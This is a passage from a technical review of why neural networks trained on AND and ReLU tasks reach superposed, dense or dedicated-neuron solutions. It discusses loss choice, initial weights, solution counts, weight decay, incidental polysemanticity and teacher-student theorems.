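The partial solution has a far lower loss than the dense circuit under plain squared error, but a higher loss once the errors are reweighted. Reweighting has much the same effect as a higher exponent, since both increase the penalty for one large error on a true function relative to many small errors on false ones. This may be why sharing appeared on ANDs under a squared-error loss but needed a higher exponent in the ReLU task.

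A fourth-power loss should favour sharing on ANDs even without reweighting, but only if the network shrinks its outputs. At this width, the best shrinkage would leave the outputs for true ANDs at about ½, the cut-off for rounding. A wider layer would need less shrinkage.

The codes themselves carry over less well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to use the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, though they call the match suggestive rather than exact. Both networks connect each input to a small subset of the neurons. In the random-subset construction, the readout computes v₁ AND v₂ from the neurons connected to both inputs, so every pair needs several neurons in common. In the ReLU network, however, a shared neuron only causes interference. Two of its codes have 0.55 neurons in common on average, so at least 45% of pairs have none, and a readout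 that relied on shared neurons could not compute the AND for those pairs.

The tasks also require different things of a neuron. The ReLU of an input depends on that input alone, so the network succeeds if it keeps the inputs separate and suppresses the negative ones. An AND depends on two inputs, so the hidden layer has to respond to their combination. Evidence that 50 neurons can compute 100 ReLUs therefore only indirectly indicates how many ANDs they could compute.

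Two experiments would test how far the loss's effect extends. One is to train the ReLU network on squared error but count each active input's own output as much as the other 99 together. By the calculation above, the shared solution would then have about one fiftieth of the half-served network's loss, so it should appear without a higher exponent. The other is to train the universal-AND network on squared error without Newgas's reweighting. At 1,000 neurons, the first layer's weights would show whether training replaces the dense circuit with dedicated neurons for some ANDs or with outputs that are almost always false.

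## Why training reaches one solution rather than another

The loss determines how good each solution is, but gradient descent does not always end at the best one. With 10,000 neurons, Newgas's networks were large enough to compute all 4,950 ANDs without error, yet training still produced the noisy dense circuit. Researchers have suggested that, besides the loss, the random starting weights, the huge number of overlapping solutions, weight decay and chance events early in training affect which solution is reached.

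### Random starting weights

Random weights already give the network a rough code for every AND, because about a quarter of the neurons have positive weights on both of that AND's inputs. Training could build on this code by strengthening those weights.

The gradient shows how this might work for a network with one output. When a neuron is active, one training step changes its weight on input vᵢ by

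−η · e · r · vᵢ

where η is the step size, e is the output minus the correct answer, and r is the neuron's readout weight. Suppose the formula contains v₁ AND v₂, and r is positive. If both inputs are true and the output is too low, both weights rise by the same amount. If only v₁ is true and the output is too high, the weight on v₁ falls. Neurons that vote "true" therefore tend to end up with similar weights on the two inputs.

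For a neuron that pushes the output toward "false", r is negative and the changes go in the opposite direction. Suppose the neuron starts with a positive weight on v₁ and a negative weight on v₂. Examples with only v₁ true raise the positive weight. Examples with only v₂ true usually leave the neuron inactive, so the negative weight doesn't change. The weights therefore keep their opposite signs, and their starting values determine which input gets which sign.

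Adler and colleagues tracked these patterns over 20 epochs in networks with 32 neurons and four ANDs of four inputs each. At the start, each sign pattern was about as common as expected by chance, so each AND had about one neuron that pushed the output toward "true" and had positive weights on all four of its inputs. This all-positive pattern spread quickly during the first epoch and stopped spreading after the second.

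At that point the reported error was still about 55%. If the correct answer was "true" for half the examples, as in their scaling study, that would be worse than guessing. The figure may therefore be a loss of about 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a network that guesses.

The "false"-voting neurons took longer to settle. A pattern of two positive and two negative weights spread first, then a pattern of one positive and three negative weights replaced much of it. The error disappeared only after this.

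The second pattern may be better because it makes a neuron active on more of the near misses, in which three of an AND's four inputs are true. A neuron with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and no bias is inactive when the AND is complete and active on two of the four near misses. A neuron with weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1 is also inactive when the AND is complete, but it is active on three of the near misses.

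The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Counting signs misses changes in the size of the weights, so the "true"-voting neurons may have kept improving after their signs settled. Freezing those neurons after the second epoch would show whether the other neurons account for the rest of the improvement.

Training creates new patterns as well as strengthening those present at initialization. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, Adler and colleagues found about 14 all-positive neurons per AND, compared with the two expected by chance. In another task, their network had to detect four consecutive true values among 128 inputs. All 70 neurons that belonged to codes ended up with negative biases, although their biases had started anywhere between −1 and 1.

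The mix of examples matters too. When 90% of the training examples were true, very few neurons voted "false".

There is a more general reason to expect the starting weights to matter. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed for gradient descent to learn*, as the title of *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) puts it, and the paper proves that random neurons already correlate noticeably with products of a few inputs. With true and false written as 1 and −1,

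v₁ AND v₂ = ¼(1 + v₁ + v₂ + v₁v₂)

so ANDs of two inputs pass this test. But the test concerns the function, not the circuit. Dedicated neurons, shared codes and the dense circuit all compute the same ANDs, so it can't explain why training prefers one of them.

### Counting the solutions

Adler and colleagues suggest that training reaches overlapping codes rather than other solutions because there are so many of them. More possible codes probably means more local minima, which are points where no small change lowers the loss. Gradient descent would then be more likely to reach a minimum with overlapping codes and get stuck there.

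Their example with eight ANDs and 16 neurons shows how lopsided the numbers are:

| Arrangement | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| One neuron for each AND, the rest unused | 5.2 × 10⁸ |
| No neuron used for more than one AND | fewer than 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Five neurons for each AND, any overlap | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Five neurons for each AND, no two codes sharing more than two | about 2 × 10²⁷ |

Even with the limit on overlap, shared codes outnumber unshared arrangements by about a trillion to one.

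The weights are continuous, so how often gradient descent reaches each kind of solution depends on how many starting points lead to it. These numbers don't measure that, and most starting points could lead to a rare arrangement. Adler and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis and call for more evidence or a proof.

Which solution training reaches depends on more than how many solutions of each kind exist. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained networks on ORs of ANDs in which no input appears twice, the same type of formula as in Adler and colleagues' example. The networks' neurons lined up with single ANDs, even though many other solutions also had zero training error.

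Two differences between the experiments could explain their opposite results. Bronstein and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly, so about half of the variables were true, whereas Adler and colleagues used sparse inputs. Bronstein and colleagues also used a convex network. With one layer of ReLUs, this normally means no readout weight is negative, which would rule out neurons that push the output toward "false". Training the same convex network on sparse inputs would separate the two explanations.

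### Weight decay

Newgas suspects that weight decay favours the dense circuit. A tempting argument is that spreading one function over many neurons lowers the sum of squared weights, which is what weight decay penalises. If n identical neurons share a readout weight of 1, each needs only 1/n, and their squares add up to

n · (1/n)² = 1/n

However, this leaves out the input weights. The neuron ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) has two input weights of 1, a bias of −1 and a readout weight of 1, so its squares add up to 4. Ten copies with a tenth of the readout weight each have a total of 30.1. The best way to split the neuron is to divide all its weights and its bias by √n. The n copies together then compute the same function, and the sum of squares is

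n · 4/n = 4

Splitting a neuron therefore gains nothing by itself. But weight decay can favour sharing on the universal-AND task, because the same input weights then help compute thousands of ANDs. The table compares three solutions for 4,950 neurons and three true inputs, using Newgas's example weights for the dense circuit. Each solution's two layers are scaled to minimise the sum of squared weights, and the root mean square error counts the three kinds of pairs equally.

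| Solution | Root mean square error | Sum of squared weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | 0 | about 24,000 |
| Dense circuit | 0.03 | about 6,500 |
| 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ) | 0.26 | about 1,100 |

The dense circuit's sum of squares is about a quarter of the dedicated solution's. It doesn't depend on the width, so extra neurons reduce the dense circuit's error without increasing the penalty.

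If the loss is the root mean square error plus a coefficient times the sum of squared weights, the dense circuit has a lower loss than dedicated neurons once the coefficient exceeds about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Above about 4 × 10⁻⁵, the additive solution has the lowest loss of the three. Even weak weight decay could therefore make the dense circuit the better solution at this width, but strong weight decay should destroy it.

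None of Newgas's main experiments removes weight decay, so they don't test this. Even without weight decay, gradient descent might fail to find dedicated neurons. The trained weights provide another check on weight decay's influence. At an exact minimum of loss plus penalty, each neuron's input weights and bias have the same sum of squares as its readout weights. The calculation above then gives input weights of about 6/√d, while Newgas reports about 1/√d. Both shrink with width at the same rate, but if the sixfold difference in size is real, weight decay had not finished balancing the layers and may have had less influence than the table suggests.

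For a formula with a single output, a preference for small weights can have the opposite effect. Bronstein and colleagues build on results connecting gradient descent to the smallest weights that fit the data, even without an explicit penalty on weight size. They prove that, in their setting, the networks with the smallest weights are exactly those whose neurons line up with single ANDs. Training cannot end at a network that memorises individual examples, at least in the idealised limit of very small steps.

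Adler and colleagues' networks shared neurons, although the descriptions of their training list the loss, optimiser and learning rate but no weight decay. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to be necessary for sharing in general, but it remains a reasonable explanation for the dense circuit in very wide layers.

### Shared neurons by accident

Two features may also end up on the same neuron because its initial weights happened to suit both. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, and the sharing is incidental because the network had enough neurons to avoid it.

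*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report, describes a network that only has to reproduce its input. Exactly one feature is active at a time, and there are at least as many neurons as features. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations pushes every nonzero weight towards zero at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes its weights grow in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature usually has a single neuron representing it.

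Any two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/d. In half of these cases, the two weights have opposite signs. Positive values of the neuron can then represent one feature and negative values the other, and a ReLU on each output removes the wrong one. Sharing the neuron this way does not increase the loss, so training does not separate the features. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them.

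With m features, the expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

m²/(4d)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons when d = 256 and four when d = 4,096. The experiments covered this range and matched it fairly well. Eliminating accidental sharing just by adding neurons would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

The same formula predicts far less neuron sharing than the AND networks show. For eight ANDs and 16 neurons, it predicts about one shared neuron, but a single neuron in Adler and colleagues' example responds to four ANDs. For the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, it predicts about 600 shared neurons, whereas every neuron in Newgas's network contributes to every AND.

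The penalty probably explains much of this difference. A penalty on absolute activations can drive small weights to zero, but ordinary weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so it has little effect on small ones. When a commenter on the preliminary report asked what would happen without the activation penalty, the reply was that every neuron would have nonzero weights on every feature. That is closer to what Newgas found, although in a network without hidden ReLUs such dense weights mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

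The same commenter expected accidental sharing to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if several features could be active together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on assuming that features are not active together, but thought this fairly realistic because unrelated features rarely occur together. The assumption fits ANDs poorly, since an AND can be true only if at least two inputs are true.

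They also propose undoing accidental sharing by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training. If the sharing was an accident, each copy might specialise in one feature. Nobody seems to have tried this on the dense circuit. Kong and colleagues ran a similar neuron-splitting experiment, but they divided the input weights between the copies.

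### Theorems about learning many functions

Theorems about learning several functions at once often involve a fixed "teacher" network that supplies the correct answers and a "student" network that learns to reproduce them. In the setup closest to computing more ANDs than there are neurons, the student has fewer neurons than its teacher.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a result that covers this case. Their teacher is a sum of P functions, each of which depends on the input along one of P perpendicular directions. Gradient descent recovers the K strongest functions if the student has about K·log K neurons. K can be much smaller than P, so the student can have fewer neurons than the teacher has functions. Such a student misses the weaker functions, so its solution is partial rather than superposed.

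Each recovered function gets its own neuron, and the starting weights largely determine which one. The learning time is inversely proportional to the function's strength and to at least the square of the neuron's initial overlap with it. Doubling the overlap therefore makes learning at least four times as fast. Once one neuron has learned a function, that function no longer contributes to the error, so training stops pushing other neurons toward it. If all P functions are equally strong and the student has learned half of them, half of the initial squared error remains.

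The theorem does not apply directly to the universal-AND task. It assumes normally distributed inputs and a single summed output, and its condition on the activation function excludes ReLU. It also assumes perpendicular directions, so there can't be more functions than inputs, whereas 100 inputs have 4,950 pairwise ANDs.

A student network with too few neurons may also combine functions. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) studies students with n neurons and teachers with k, where n is smaller than k. It proves that the gradient is zero when some student neurons copy single teacher neurons and others average groups of them. The best such arrangement has n − 1 copies and one neuron that averages the remaining teacher neurons. With 50 student neurons and 100 teacher neurons, this gives 49 copies and one average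 of the other 51.

Training doesn't necessarily end where the gradient is zero. In the paper's experiments, it ended either at this arrangement or at one where each student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. The proof assumes a smooth activation function and normally distributed inputs, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results. These results resemble those from the network that computed half of 100 ReLUs under squared error, although that network had 100 separate outputs.

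Neglecting functions can even help when data are scarce. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), with only two examples per input weight in the teacher, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of the same width. This is unlikely to matter for Newgas's default network, which saw every possible input many times.

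*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that gradient descent can learn circuits of two-input gates if the gates correlate suitably with the final output, but most guarantees of this kind assume very wide networks. Like the results above, these theorems don't show gradient descent learning more Boolean functions than there are neurons, with a separate accurate output for each. Shi and colleagues also consider it an open question under what conditions training finds such circuits.

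The theorems suggest one possible cause that would be easy to test, which is the size of the starting weights. Ren and colleagues start with extremely small weights, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes evidence that small starting weights lead nonlinear networks to sparse solutions. Newgas could retrain the 10,000-neuron network from much smaller weights, with and without weight decay. If dedicated neurons appeared, the size of the starting weights would be at least part of the reason training had produced the dense circuit.
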